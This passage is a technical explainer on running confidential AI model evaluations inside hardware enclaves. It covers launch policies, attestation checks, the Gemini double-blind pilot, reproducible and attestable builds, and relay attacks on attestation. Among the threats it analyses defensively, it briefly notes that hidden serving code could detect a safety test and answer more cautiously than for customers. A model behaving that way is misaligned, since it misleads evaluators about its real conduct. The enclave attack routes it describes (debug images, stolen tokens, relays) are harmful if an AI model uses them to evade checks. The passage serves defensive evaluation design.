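Results:            11 whole-number scores from 0 to 100,
                    encrypted to the two public keys below
Result keys:        company key, evaluator key
Runs:               3
Key release ends:   31 March 2027
Changes:            both signatures needed; either party
                    may stop further runs alone
```

The policy reaches the compartments the same way as the launch-time list of peers. The two parties keep their signatures in a separate file, because adding a signature to the policy would change the policy's hash.

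Different parts of the system enforce different lines of the policy. The measurements, CPU settings and GPU mode appear in the evidence, so the key services and the compartments can check them. The owners' key services apply the expiry date and count the runs, since a host could give a compartment the wrong time or restart it to reset a counter. The lines on logs and results take effect only if the measured programs read and follow them, so both parties must confirm this from the code before they sign.

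Leaving out any line creates an opening for someone:

| Missing line | Who could exploit it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving measurement | The company | Run program 18, which copies out the prompts |
| Testing measurement | The evaluator | Run a program that saves every answer and use the answers to train another model |
| Debug mode off | The operator of either machine | Read the compartment's memory |
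| GPU mode | The operator of the serving machine | Select DEVTOOLS, so that the model runs normally without GPU protection |
| Operator settings | The operator of either machine | Start the approved program with a command that redirects its output |
| Logs | The company | Collect prompts from the serving program's error messages |
| Results and their recipients | Either party | Take prompts or full answers out as "results", or send the scores to someone else |
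| Number of runs | The evaluator | Repeat the test with slightly different prompts to learn more about the model |
| Expiry date | Anyone who later finds a flaw in the old software | Start the old version again and obtain the keys |
| Second signature | The party that signs | Replace 17 with 18, or 42 with a program of its own |

The results line also limits how much information the scores can leak. Eleven scores with 101 possible values each can carry at most 11 × log<sub>2</sub>(101), or about 73 bits, per run. Even a dishonest testing program could send out no more than about 220 bits through the scores in three runs, far too little to copy a model. The limit doesn't cover other routes, such as the timing of network traffic.

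Pey and colleagues tested Confidential Space with Intel's attestation service and data stored at Amazon, and found a realistic case of a missing debug check. Google offers a debug version of the operating system image that allows remote login. If the access policy does not require a production image, for instance by checking Google's support labels, an operator can run the approved program on the debug image, steal its access token and use it to reach the data. Pey and colleagues listed no existing control against this mistake and recommended clearer guidance for policy authors. They found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation of Confidential Space.

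This problem is separate from the CPU's debug mode. In Confidential Space, the container's digest doesn't cover the operating system beneath it, so the policy has to check the operating system separately. In the policy above, measurements 17 and 42 would have to cover each whole virtual machine, including its operating system.

The policy does not make the data safe. Google Cloud warns that a malicious data owner could supply malformed input to exploit a flaw in the approved program. The evaluator's prompts could attack the serving compartment in the same way, so the serving program has to treat them as hostile even after every check has passed.

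### Getting both parties to sign

Much of the negotiation can happen before anyone uses real secrets. Google Cloud's *Create and customize workloads* suggests questions the program's author can ask the data owners, such as how the program should process the data, what format the output should have, where it should go and whether everyone will see the same result. Google then recommends trying the program on mock data, first with the debug image and light checks, and tightening the checks as the program matures. All parties sign off before it handles confidential data in production. AVERI and Google DeepMind likewise both had to approve the enclave's contents before their test could run.

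NVIDIA says the two parties don't usually need unrestricted access to each other's source code, and can instead agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the key-release policy. This gives them a definite list to negotiate, but the serving code that handles an evaluator's prompts is still hidden from the evaluator.

Separate votes, like those in Azure Clean Rooms, can keep a dispute about one item from holding up the others. Microsoft also suggests a compromise for when a data owner fears that the application's logs could reveal its data. The logs can go to storage the owner controls, encrypted with the owner's key. The owner inspects them and passes them to the developer only if satisfied. In the running example, the evaluator could hold the serving program's logs this way. The company would have to agree, since the logs might also reveal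 how its serving code works.

If the parties still disagree about whether a program is safe, they could ask an outside organisation to decide. PALAEMON allows such an organisation to sit on the board. On a board with three members and a threshold of two, the outsider could break a tie, but it could also help one party admit a program that the other considers dangerous. The company and the evaluator could instead limit the outsider to a role such as confirming that a security patch changes nothing else, and agree in advance to accept its finding. They would then have to trust its judgement on that question.

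If the launch policy has an expiry date and the parties cannot agree on a renewal, the key services stop releasing the weights and prompts after that date. This protects both sides' secrets, but it favours whichever party would rather have no evaluation. A company that expects a poor score can let the policy lapse, and the evaluator cannot force another run by technical means.

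## Whether two parties need a neutral component

A company and an evaluator that can agree on a launch policy may also be able to enforce it without a third party. Evaluations and prototypes from 2024 to 2026 offer some indirect evidence of this. The evidence is indirect because each trial put both sides' material into one shared enclave, so no enclave had to recognise another. A shared enclave also does part of a neutral component's job, since it can refuse to run anything unless both sides have approved it. The trials are more informative about who checked the attestation evidence and whether that checker had an interest in the outcome.

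### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried the idea in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was effectively a practice run with no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions.

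Each organisation ran a server that held its real material and a mock version in the same format with invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code against the mock versions and submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real material to an enclave on Microsoft Azure that used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

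The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control of an evaluation. The trial supports this conclusion for public material, but lawyers and security staff would probably need far more than half an hour to approve a run on secret weights.

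Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services checked the evidence. Anyone could run such a service, according to the 2024 account, but the parties have to trust whoever does. Microsoft had supplied neither the model nor the questions, but it was vouching for machines in its own cloud, so the parties still had to trust their cloud provider.

### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides, an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

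OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations, the first by AVERI and the second by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used a private set designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

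Both evaluations used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on data that the code's author cannot see. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers its weights and serving code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. It starts with an operating system, drivers and PySyft.
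3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sets of code must fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version for the other to develop against. With a standard interface, they only need to say which one they are using.
5. Each party uploads its code and private material.
6. Each reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and sends its approval to the enclave.
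7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose when submitting it.

Because both parties must approve a program, the party that launched the enclave cannot run one alone. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off. The evaluator could try again after a shutdown, but the timing still matters if both parties are due the result and the company is the host. If the company's copy arrives first and shows a poor score, the company could switch the enclave off before the evaluator's copy leaves. Sending the evaluator's copy first would prevent this.

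PySyft was the pilot's closest thing to a neutral component. Neither Google nor the evaluators wrote it, and it held both approvals. OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders, but the code is open source, so an evaluator can inspect it instead of relying on OpenMined's independence.

The pilot required less of the technology than the running example does in one respect. The general design sends only aggregate scores to the evaluator. But in the first evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them, so full answers left the enclave. Google had little reason to object, because any customer can get answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A company testing an unreleased model might insist on sharing only scores, in which case the enclave would also have to judge the answers.

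### When the model owner also checks the evidence

In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant verifies the enclave for itself, so nobody has to rely on another participant's verdict or on a central verification service.

Trask and colleagues say in their discussion of the pilot's limits that it instead relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which "increases the trust placed in" Google.

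This departure is serious because the security argument depends on the cloud provider and the hardware maker being separate companies. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can defeat an enclave only by colluding with the hardware maker. That reassures an ordinary customer, since Google and Intel have little reason to conspire against it. AVERI, however, wanted to keep its prompts from Google, which owned both the model and the cloud. If AVERI had checked an Intel signature itself, Google would still have needed Intel's help to see the prompts. If AVERI instead relies on a Google service to confirm that the machine is protected, that service could approve an unprotected machine without Intel's help.

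Doing so would take deliberate fraud by a company with a lot to lose. The pilot still guards against the more ordinary danger that prompts end up in a log and the log ends up in training data, because an enclave prevents that accident no matter who verifies it. But the evaluator still relies on Google not to cheat deliberately, much as it would under a contract. The 2024 trial had a more independent verifier than the pilot, even though only the pilot involved confidential material.

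ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says confidential computing is not enough by itself to secure a whole system, and that providers need to let customers attest the entire trusted computing base. For an evaluator in AVERI's position, that would mean receiving the chip makers' signed evidence and checking it on its own machine.

### What the NCC Group review covers

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Confidential Space, the service that hosted the pilot. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on the review between 5 May and 2 June 2025. Pey and colleagues reported seven low-risk problems and five informational points, but no problems rated medium-risk or higher.

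They also concluded that the arrangement they reviewed removes the need for implicit trust in Google, but that conclusion depends on two other companies. Intel's attestation service verified the evidence, and Amazon's cloud held the confidential data and released it only to a program with a valid token from Intel. Someone who corrupted Intel's service would still need an accomplice inside Google. The conclusion does not apply to the Gemini pilot, where Google's own services verified the evidence.

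Even Intel's service still depends partly on Google, because it relies on reference values and policies that Google signs and supplies. Pey and colleagues recommend having several people approve each change, which protects against a rogue employee but would not stop Google as a company from signing a false value. An evaluator also cannot recompute the values for the operating system, since Trask and colleagues say that outsiders cannot reproduce its individual builds.

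One of the low-risk findings deserves more attention when Google is the other party. Most processes in the virtual machine ran with full administrator rights and without a sandbox. Some communicated with systems outside the virtual machine, so they could potentially be attacked from Google's control network, and a successful attack could expose the memory of the program handling the confidential data. Pey and colleagues rated this low-risk because it would be hard to exploit. That rating seems fair for a bank renting a machine from Google, but an evaluator testing Google's model would want the problem fixed first.

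The testers also wrote a program that copied an attestation token out of a production virtual machine. They then exchanged the token for valid cloud credentials from an outside computer. They recommended that tokens be usable only from the machine that received them.

Intel TDX itself was outside the review, and the list of tested components does not include a GPU. The pilot depended on both.

### A regulator who approves the test

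A neutral party can also be an institution that approves the test in advance. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data, which the model company never sees. The enclave starts from a public software image and publishes evidence containing a fresh encryption key. The auditor and the company check the evidence, then use the key to encrypt the material they send in. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and produces one aggregate result. A signed record in a public log ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

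A user can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one that got that result. The regulator can vouch that the test was suitable. The company has to let code it has not read run on its weights, but the sandbox and the single result protect the company.

Everyone must still trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype this is AWS, which both makes the enclaves and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of enclave, so that people can choose which signature to believe. They note that this puts the weights and prompts in several places, where one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

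The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit in memory, on ordinary processors, because the AWS enclaves it used had no GPU. The team sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
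| No enclave, one L40S GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second seems to compare ordinary processors with the GPU, since $2.61 divided by $0.12 is about 21.7. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from doing without a GPU, so the small losses that Asad and Grunseid measured on well-configured Blackwell GPUs are a better guide to current hardware.

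### Looking inside a large model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested whether an auditor could study a large model's internal activations inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and the platform of Tinfoil, a company that hosts enclaves. Tinfoil reports in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) that protection slowed the work by 33 to 38% while the auditor's tool recorded activations, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use.

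The recording tool itself added only a few percentage points. It needs the processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time, when normally a single command replays hundreds of them, and in an enclave each exchange between the two chips has to be encrypted. That mode is slow even without protection. In one set of measurements, recording without protection raised the time for a task by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and adding protection raised it to 2.168 seconds.

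Pour Demain's design also monitors and restricts what leaves the enclave. Tinfoil's account doesn't mention a model company taking part to protect its own weights, so the trial is evidence about speed and controls more than about agreement between two wary organisations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes similar access and describes three layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope of persuading more companies to take part. According to the paper, the underlying enclaves are ready for production, but the interface for recording internal signals still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

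### What each party has to trust

Some third parties require far more trust than others. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes a design in which an outside organisation hosts the whole test, and everyone relies on it to keep the weights private and the benchmark out of the model's training data. A notary or coordinator requires much less trust because it can work without seeing weights or prompts, but it still decides which programs may receive them.

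The table compares the two options for the running example, with separate serving and testing compartments. It assumes that each owner keeps its own key service and that both owners must sign any change to the neutral component's list.

| What is at stake | Direct checks between compartments | With a neutral component |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's prompts | The evaluator trusts the chip makers, the serving program, and its own testing program and key service | The same, plus the component's code and hardware |
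| The company's weights | The company trusts the chip makers, and its own serving program and key service | The same |
| The model's answers | The company trusts the chip makers and the testing program | The same, plus the component's code and hardware |
| Reading the other side's evidence | Each compartment must do it correctly | The component must do it correctly |
| Finishing the run | Either party can stop it | Either party can stop it, and so can a failure of the component when a compartment needs it |

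The neutral component therefore adds to what the parties must trust. A serving program that copies out prompts is just as dangerous when a third enclave has approved its measurement. In return, the component reads the evidence for both parties, a job that a small evaluator could easily get wrong.

The evaluator also has more to lose from a bad approval than the company does. A leaky serving program exposes the evaluator's prompts. A bad testing program exposes the model's answers, but it exposes the weights only if its prompts also exploit a flaw in the serving code.

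Another way to compare the arrangements is to ask who would have to cheat to get the prompts, assuming that the approved programs have no flaws and nobody breaks the hardware:

| Arrangement | Who could obtain the prompts |
|---|---|
| The company runs the verification service | The company alone |
| An outside service verifies, but the company signs the reference values | The company alone, by signing false values |
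| The evaluator checks the chip makers' signatures and the agreed measurements itself | The company together with a chip maker |
| A neutral component whose list needs both signatures | The company together with a chip maker |
| A neutral component whose list needs two of three signatures | The company together with the third signer |

The Gemini pilot belongs in the first row. Moving it to the third would not require a neutral component. The evaluator only needs a verifier that the company doesn't control, such as the evaluator's own software or a service it hires, and the company can choose a different one. Neither has to persuade the other that its verifier is impartial.

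An evaluator who doubts any single verifier can use two. Suppose each wrongly approves a bad machine once in 100 cases, independently of the other. If the evaluator requires both to approve, the chance of a mistake is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If it accepts approval from either, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or about 1 in 50. These figures don't hold if both verifiers use the same reference values, because one false value would then make both wrong. Since both verifiers check the same enclave, the prompts stay in one place, which avoids the drawback that Schnabl and colleagues found in using several enclaves.

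Direct checks therefore look better when one company and one evaluator are running an agreed test. The third party would remove some engineering work, but the trials suggest that most of the effort goes elsewhere. Machines took up about 4% of the time in the 2024 trial. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and a component that compares hashes can't do either of those.

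A neutral component becomes more useful as more organisations join. If five companies each worked with the same 20 evaluators, there would be 100 pairs, each with its own list to maintain. A shared component would need only 25 connections. Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure site, and Trask and colleagues made that their long-term goal in 2026. The padlock is simple for users because third-party certificate authorities have already done the checking. A neutral component could do the same for evaluations, but each of the 100 pairs would still need its own code review unless evaluators accepted one another's reviews.

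## What a matching measurement says about code one side may not read

An evaluator who is not allowed to read the serving program can still compare the measurement in its attestation evidence with the one in the launch policy. A match shows that the agreed program is running, but not what it does with the prompts.

The company supplied the measurement in the policy. Suppose it says that measurement 17 belongs to a program that deletes each prompt after answering it. If the program actually copies the prompts out, every check still passes. As Imamura writes in *Attestable Audit* (2026), the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running" and has to trust the developer about everything else.

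To learn whether program 17 is safe, the evaluator needs to know which source code produced it, and someone has to read and assess that source.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

A reproducible build always turns the same source into the same program, bit for bit. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb, 2021) describes how this creates trust when several independent builders compile the source and compare their results. An evaluator with access to the serving source could build it, measure the result and check whether the measurement is 17.

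The idea responds to an old worry that a compiler could insert malware that appears nowhere in the source. Ken Thompson explained how this could happen in his lecture for the 1983 Turing Award. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), Bitcoin Core adopted reproducible builds in 2011 so that nobody could slip wallet-stealing code into the distributed program. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 attack of this kind, in which intruders added code to SolarWinds' network software on the company's build server while its source repository stayed clean.

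Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substitution. Suppose the company shows clean source but launches the leaky program, whose measurement is 18, and gives 18 as the expected measurement. Nine careless or dishonest rebuilders confirm 18, but a tenth rebuilder gets 17 and publishes it. The evaluator doesn't have to go with the majority, because anyone can repeat the build and every honest attempt gives 17.

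This only works if the build normally reproduces. Otherwise, a mismatch may just mean that two people built the program on different days. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and found several causes of mismatches:

| Cause | How it changes the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler writes the build time into the program | Several developers called this a common problem |
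| Build paths | The compiler records the folder it ran in | The SGX version of CCF, Microsoft's ledger software, matched only in the folder `/_w/CCF` |
| Unpinned dependencies | The build downloads whichever library version is current | Ternoa's developers no longer know all the dependencies behind their own release |
| Undocumented build machine | Different system tools produce different output | Gramine's instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but its release came from Debian 11 |
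| Keys and certificates | Each build creates a new one, or needs one that outsiders lack | Nginx-SGX puts a fresh certificate in every build |

Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked either public source code or a reference value to compare with. Wilde and colleagues reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them, including MarbleRun, only after the developers supplied missing details. Apache Teaclave's development kit did not match, and its developers did not reply. CCF's newer AMD version matched using only the public instructions.

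Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used strict build tools such as Nix were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. The tools help because they pin every input by its hash, although teams that choose them probably also care more about reproducibility. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that a full-time employee had spent five to six weeks making a project reproducible. A company could afford that for a serving program that many evaluators will check.

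On Intel TDX, an evaluator should rebuild the software and compare every register that the launch policy relies on, because some registers can match when others do not. When Wilde and colleagues rebuilt the TDX version of the blockchain platform Secret Network, the initial measurement and one of the four later registers matched the release, but the other three did not.

Rebuilding also requires the source, which the company may refuse to share. The company could give the source to a rebuilder bound by a confidentiality agreement, but the evaluator then depends on that rebuilder being honest, because nobody else can repeat the build.

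### Building inside an enclave

Hugenroth and colleagues replace the second build with a certificate from the first. In their attestable builds, the compiler runs inside an enclave:

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image.
2. A small supervising program inside it opens a sandbox and downloads the source there.
3. The supervisor records a hash of the source before any of the project's own build scripts run, and accepts no later changes to that record.
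4. The scripts build the program in the sandbox, where they cannot alter the record.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the image's measurement, the hash of the source and the hash of the finished program.

The build doesn't have to be repeatable, because the certificate describes one run. Hugenroth and colleagues demonstrated this on five Debian packages that still did not build reproducibly. Across their eleven test projects, building in the enclave took about 14% longer than on an ordinary server, or 62% longer with a hardened sandbox. Starting each enclave added about 42 seconds.

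The source can stay secret too. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build service whose customer checks the build enclave's evidence before sending any code. The code then travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the machine's operator never sees the source. In the running example, an auditor could read the serving code under a confidentiality agreement and sign its hash. The build certificate would then connect that hash to measurement 17, without the auditor having to build anything.

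The evaluator has to trust more hardware in exchange. Imamura notes in the paper on the recursion theorem that if the serving compartment runs on Intel chips but the build ran on AMD's, the evaluator depends on AMD as well. Anyone able to forge AMD evidence could certify that clean source produced program 18. Running the build on Intel hardware too avoids the second root of trust.

Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from several chip makers. If all the results match, the evaluator can rely on them as long as at least one maker's enclave is sound, even without knowing which one.

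The build enclave's own image must be reproducible from public source code, or the evaluator would have to trust whoever supplied it. Arko and Asad make theirs reproducible. They also say that a build certificate proves where a program came from but does not prove that its source code is safe.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a cryptographic alternative, a mathematical proof that a given compiler turned given source into a given program. Such proofs would remove the need for trusted build hardware, but Imamura considers them impractical for large builds because the resources they need grow with the computation.

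### Checking source that nobody outside the company reads

Imamura proposes putting the auditor in an enclave as well. Schnabl and colleagues tested a model this way, but Imamura's attestable audit examines source code. The company submits its source to a public auditing program, which runs agreed tools on it and signs the verdict together with the source's hash.

The evaluator then links the two certificates. The build certificate might state that source with hash 64 produced measurement 17, and the audit certificate might state that source with hash 64 passed the agreed checks. Both certificates must also name the same build settings. When the serving compartment presents measurement 17 in its evidence, the evaluator knows that the compartment's source passed the checks, even though the evaluator has not seen any of that source.

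How useful that is depends on the tool. A proof checker can establish that a program has a stated property under stated assumptions. A fuzzer, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, shows only that none of the inputs it tried caused a failure. The most useful tool for an evaluator would trace whether prompts can reach an output that leaves the compartment.

The company could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party prescribe the audit settings. Even then, a company that wanted to hide a leak could keep rewriting the code until the tool missed it. Limiting the number of attempts and choosing some of the tests after the company commits to a source hash would both help.

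So far, Imamura has built only the part that produces certificates. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans it with Bandit, which looks for known kinds of security weakness. An evaluator could learn little from a passed scan about whether a large serving program contains a deliberate leak. An audit of the source also doesn't cover libraries that the program loads from its environment at run time, so the evidence from the running compartment has to cover those separately.

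### Hiding code but limiting what it can call

Trask and colleagues propose letting one side hide code as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions. This relies on even secret software being built from small operations that are not secret. A model's serving code may combine matrix operations in a proprietary order, but the operations come from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. Some functions in these libraries only do calculations, and others use the network.

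The approved list therefore leaves out every function that could send data out. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list and attests the result to the other party. In simplified form, the evaluator might see:

```
prompt = receive_from(testing_compartment)
answer = [hidden: may call only add, multiply, softmax]
send_to(testing_compartment, answer)
```

The evaluator can read both lines that move data. The hidden line can transform the prompt but has no function for sending it elsewhere. The same method lets the evaluator hide part of its scoring code from the company.

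The list controls where data can go directly, but not what the hidden code computes. Hidden model code could use only additions and multiplications to recognise a safety test and answer more cautiously than it would for a customer. The score would then be misleading, even though the prompts stayed secret. Hidden scoring code could encode pieces of the model's answers in the scores, which is why the launch policy limits the size of the scores.

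The software that runs the code must also enforce the restriction, because approval alone does not. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) records that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5, which are older than the one used in the pilot, ran approved code without safety checks or proper isolation.

### What AVERI could and could not check

In the pilot, some of Gemini's proprietary code could not be inspected and was not limited to listed functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Closing that gap would have required running the model with only layers from open-source libraries.

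Isaac and colleagues say in Google DeepMind's announcement that the system can cryptographically verify that the prompts and the weights both remain private to their owners. That is too strong for the prompts, because although the enclave stopped the machine's operator from reading its memory, AVERI had to rely partly on Google's word that the uninspected code did not pass them on. Relying on Google's word was reasonable for a first trial, and the prompts were still better protected than if AVERI had sent them through the ordinary interface. An evaluator with more dangerous prompts, or less confidence in the company, might refuse the arrangement.

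A sandbox could reduce the problem without revealing the code. The hidden serving program would run without network access and could exchange data only with a small public program, which would forward answers to the testing compartment. The evaluator would then review the sandbox and the forwarding program. The sandbox would still have to let the serving program use the GPU, so the evaluator would need to examine that access too.

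Outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system's builds because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google publishes the source code and the reference values, and outsiders have validated the build process, but AVERI could not independently confirm that the values came from that code.

An attestable build seems well suited to this case. Google could give the signing key to a build enclave, which would certify the link between source and measurement without revealing the key. Hugenroth and colleagues say that attestable builds can handle signed components, which reproducible builds generally cannot.

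### What can change after launch

Even an evaluator who has read and rebuilt every line knows only what code the enclave started with. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave has signed its hash. The evaluator therefore has to check that the measured software prevents later changes.

The weights also arrive after launch, so measurement 17 does not identify the model. Imamura suggests having an open-source server hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to its evidence. The evaluator could then read all of the server's code while the weights stayed secret, and could confirm that two tests used the same model.

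Inputs can also change what a program does. A malformed prompt might exploit a bug, overwrite part of the serving program's memory and take control of the program, and the evidence would still show 17. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a running hash of everything the host passes to the program. A more privileged part of the enclave adds each input to the hash before the program can read it, so a compromised program cannot remove the input that compromised it from the hash.

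The toy list hash from earlier, which multiplies the total by seven, adds the next entry and keeps the last two digits, shows how this works:

| Inputs, in order | Running hash | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 3 (as sent) | 5, 44, 11 | **11** |
| 9, 5, 3 (host changes the order) | 9, 68, 79 | **79** |
| 5, 8, 9, 3 (host adds an input) | 5, 43, 10, 73 | **73** |

The user computes 11 from the inputs it sent and rejects a result that comes with any other value. In tests on AMD hardware and Penglai, an open-source enclave system, the method added 0.47% to the training time of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For two small image-recognition networks, it added 0.5% to 18% to inference time, depending on how many images the network processed at once.

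The current version requires the verifier to know all the inputs. In the running example, neither party does, because the company supplies the weights and the evaluator supplies the prompts. Huang and colleagues allow several users only if those users agree to share their inputs. The two parties could in principle exchange hashes of their inputs instead, to check that the host had added or altered nothing. But the company still couldn't tell from a hash whether a prompt was an ordinary question or an attack on its serving program.

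### What each side can sign for

A signature on the launch policy can mean very different things depending on how much the signer has read. For the evaluator approving measurement 17, the possibilities are roughly these:

| What the evaluator has seen | What it can sign for | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| All the source, which it has rebuilt | Program 17 comes from this source, and its reviewers found no way for prompts to leave | Its reviewers, its compiler and the chip makers |
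| All the source, with a build certificate | The same | The same, with the build enclave's compiler and hardware in place of its own compiler |
| Part of the source, with the rest limited to listed functions | The hidden code cannot send prompts out directly | The list, the tool that enforces it, and the honesty of the model's answers |
| Part of the source, with the rest unrestricted | The visible code is acceptable | The company's account of the hidden code |
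| None, but an auditor has read it and a build certificate covers it | A named auditor approved the source of program 17 | The auditor's judgement and the build enclave |
| None | The company cannot replace program 17 unnoticed | Everything program 17 does |

In the case shown in the last row, the evaluator should not sign a statement that the program is safe. MAGE can lead to this case because a company can join with an unfinished hash and keep its code private. The company can give a written warranty that program 17 keeps no prompts and sends them nowhere else. The measurement makes that promise easier to enforce because it identifies the program the promise covers. If the parties later have a dispute, an arbitrator can require the company to produce source that rebuilds to 17, or that matches the hash in a build certificate made before the test. The agreement therefore needs to require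 the company to keep that source and everything needed to build it.

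## Whether valid evidence shows which machine is answering

Genuine evidence with measurement 17 shows that the agreed program is running on some protected machine, but not which one. An evaluator that has read and rebuilt program 17 could therefore still send its prompts to the wrong place. It also needs to know that only the machine running the agreed program holds the keys to the connection that carries the prompts.

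An attacker who controls the company's network could put an ordinary server between the two compartments. When the testing compartment requests evidence, the ordinary server fetches it from the real serving compartment and passes it on. If nothing in the evidence refers to the connection, every check passes, and the testing compartment encrypts its prompts with keys that the ordinary server holds. That server can then read each prompt, forward it to the serving compartment and return the real answer, so the scores look normal.

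In a relay attack, the attacker forwards evidence from a genuine enclave so that the victim accepts a connection that ends somewhere else. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a machine the sender did not intend, and that machine passes the checks itself. It might run another copy of the same program, or the attacker might have stolen its attestation key.

Both attacks threaten all three ways of storing reference values, because these only determine which measurement to expect. Imamura says the recursion method neither strengthens nor weakens the one-way attestation it relies on. With an agreed list, the real serving compartment has received that list, so its relayed evidence also shows the right launch field. A coordinator is exposed too, because compartments have to reach it over a connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar,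 Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July 2026 that attestation in Contrast was open to relay attacks.

### Tying the evidence to one connection

A sound exchange between the two compartments could go like this:

1. Each compartment picks a fresh random value and a temporary secret number. It sends the other the random value and a public number computed from the secret.
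2. Each combines its own secret with the other's public number. Both arrive at the same shared secret and derive the connection's encryption keys from it.
3. Each obtains evidence from its hardware, after filling the free field with a hash of its role, both random values and both public numbers.
4. They exchange the evidence over the encrypted connection.
5. Each checks the evidence against the launch policy, then recomputes the hash from the numbers it sent and received itself.
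6. Each reports success to the other. The testing compartment sends the first prompt only when both checks have passed.

The second step is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In a toy version, each compartment picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23. The testing compartment picks 3 and sends 10, the remainder of 5<sup>3</sup> = 125. The serving compartment picks 5 and sends 20. The testing compartment then computes 20<sup>3</sup> and the serving compartment computes 10<sup>5</sup>, and both get a remainder of 19, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 20. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared secret from the numbers sent.

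An attacker in the middle can run a separate exchange with each side. Suppose the attacker picks 7 and sends both compartments the public number 17:

| | Testing compartment's view | Serving compartment's view |
|---|---|---|
| Testing side's public number | 10 | 17, from the attacker |
| Serving side's public number | 17, from the attacker | 20 |
| Shared secret | 14 | 21 |

The attacker can compute both 14 and 21, which would let them read everything. But the serving compartment's evidence contains a hash of 17 and 20, while the testing compartment saw 10 and 17. The testing compartment stops because the hashes differ, and the attacker cannot correct the hash without invalidating the hardware's signature.

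Each part of the exchange prevents a particular failure:

| Left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fresh random values | An attacker presents old evidence, perhaps from a machine that has since become unsafe. (Covering the checker's own temporary number also prevents this, since that number is new each time.) |
| Temporary secrets | Whoever steals a long-lived secret can read recorded connections as well as future ones |
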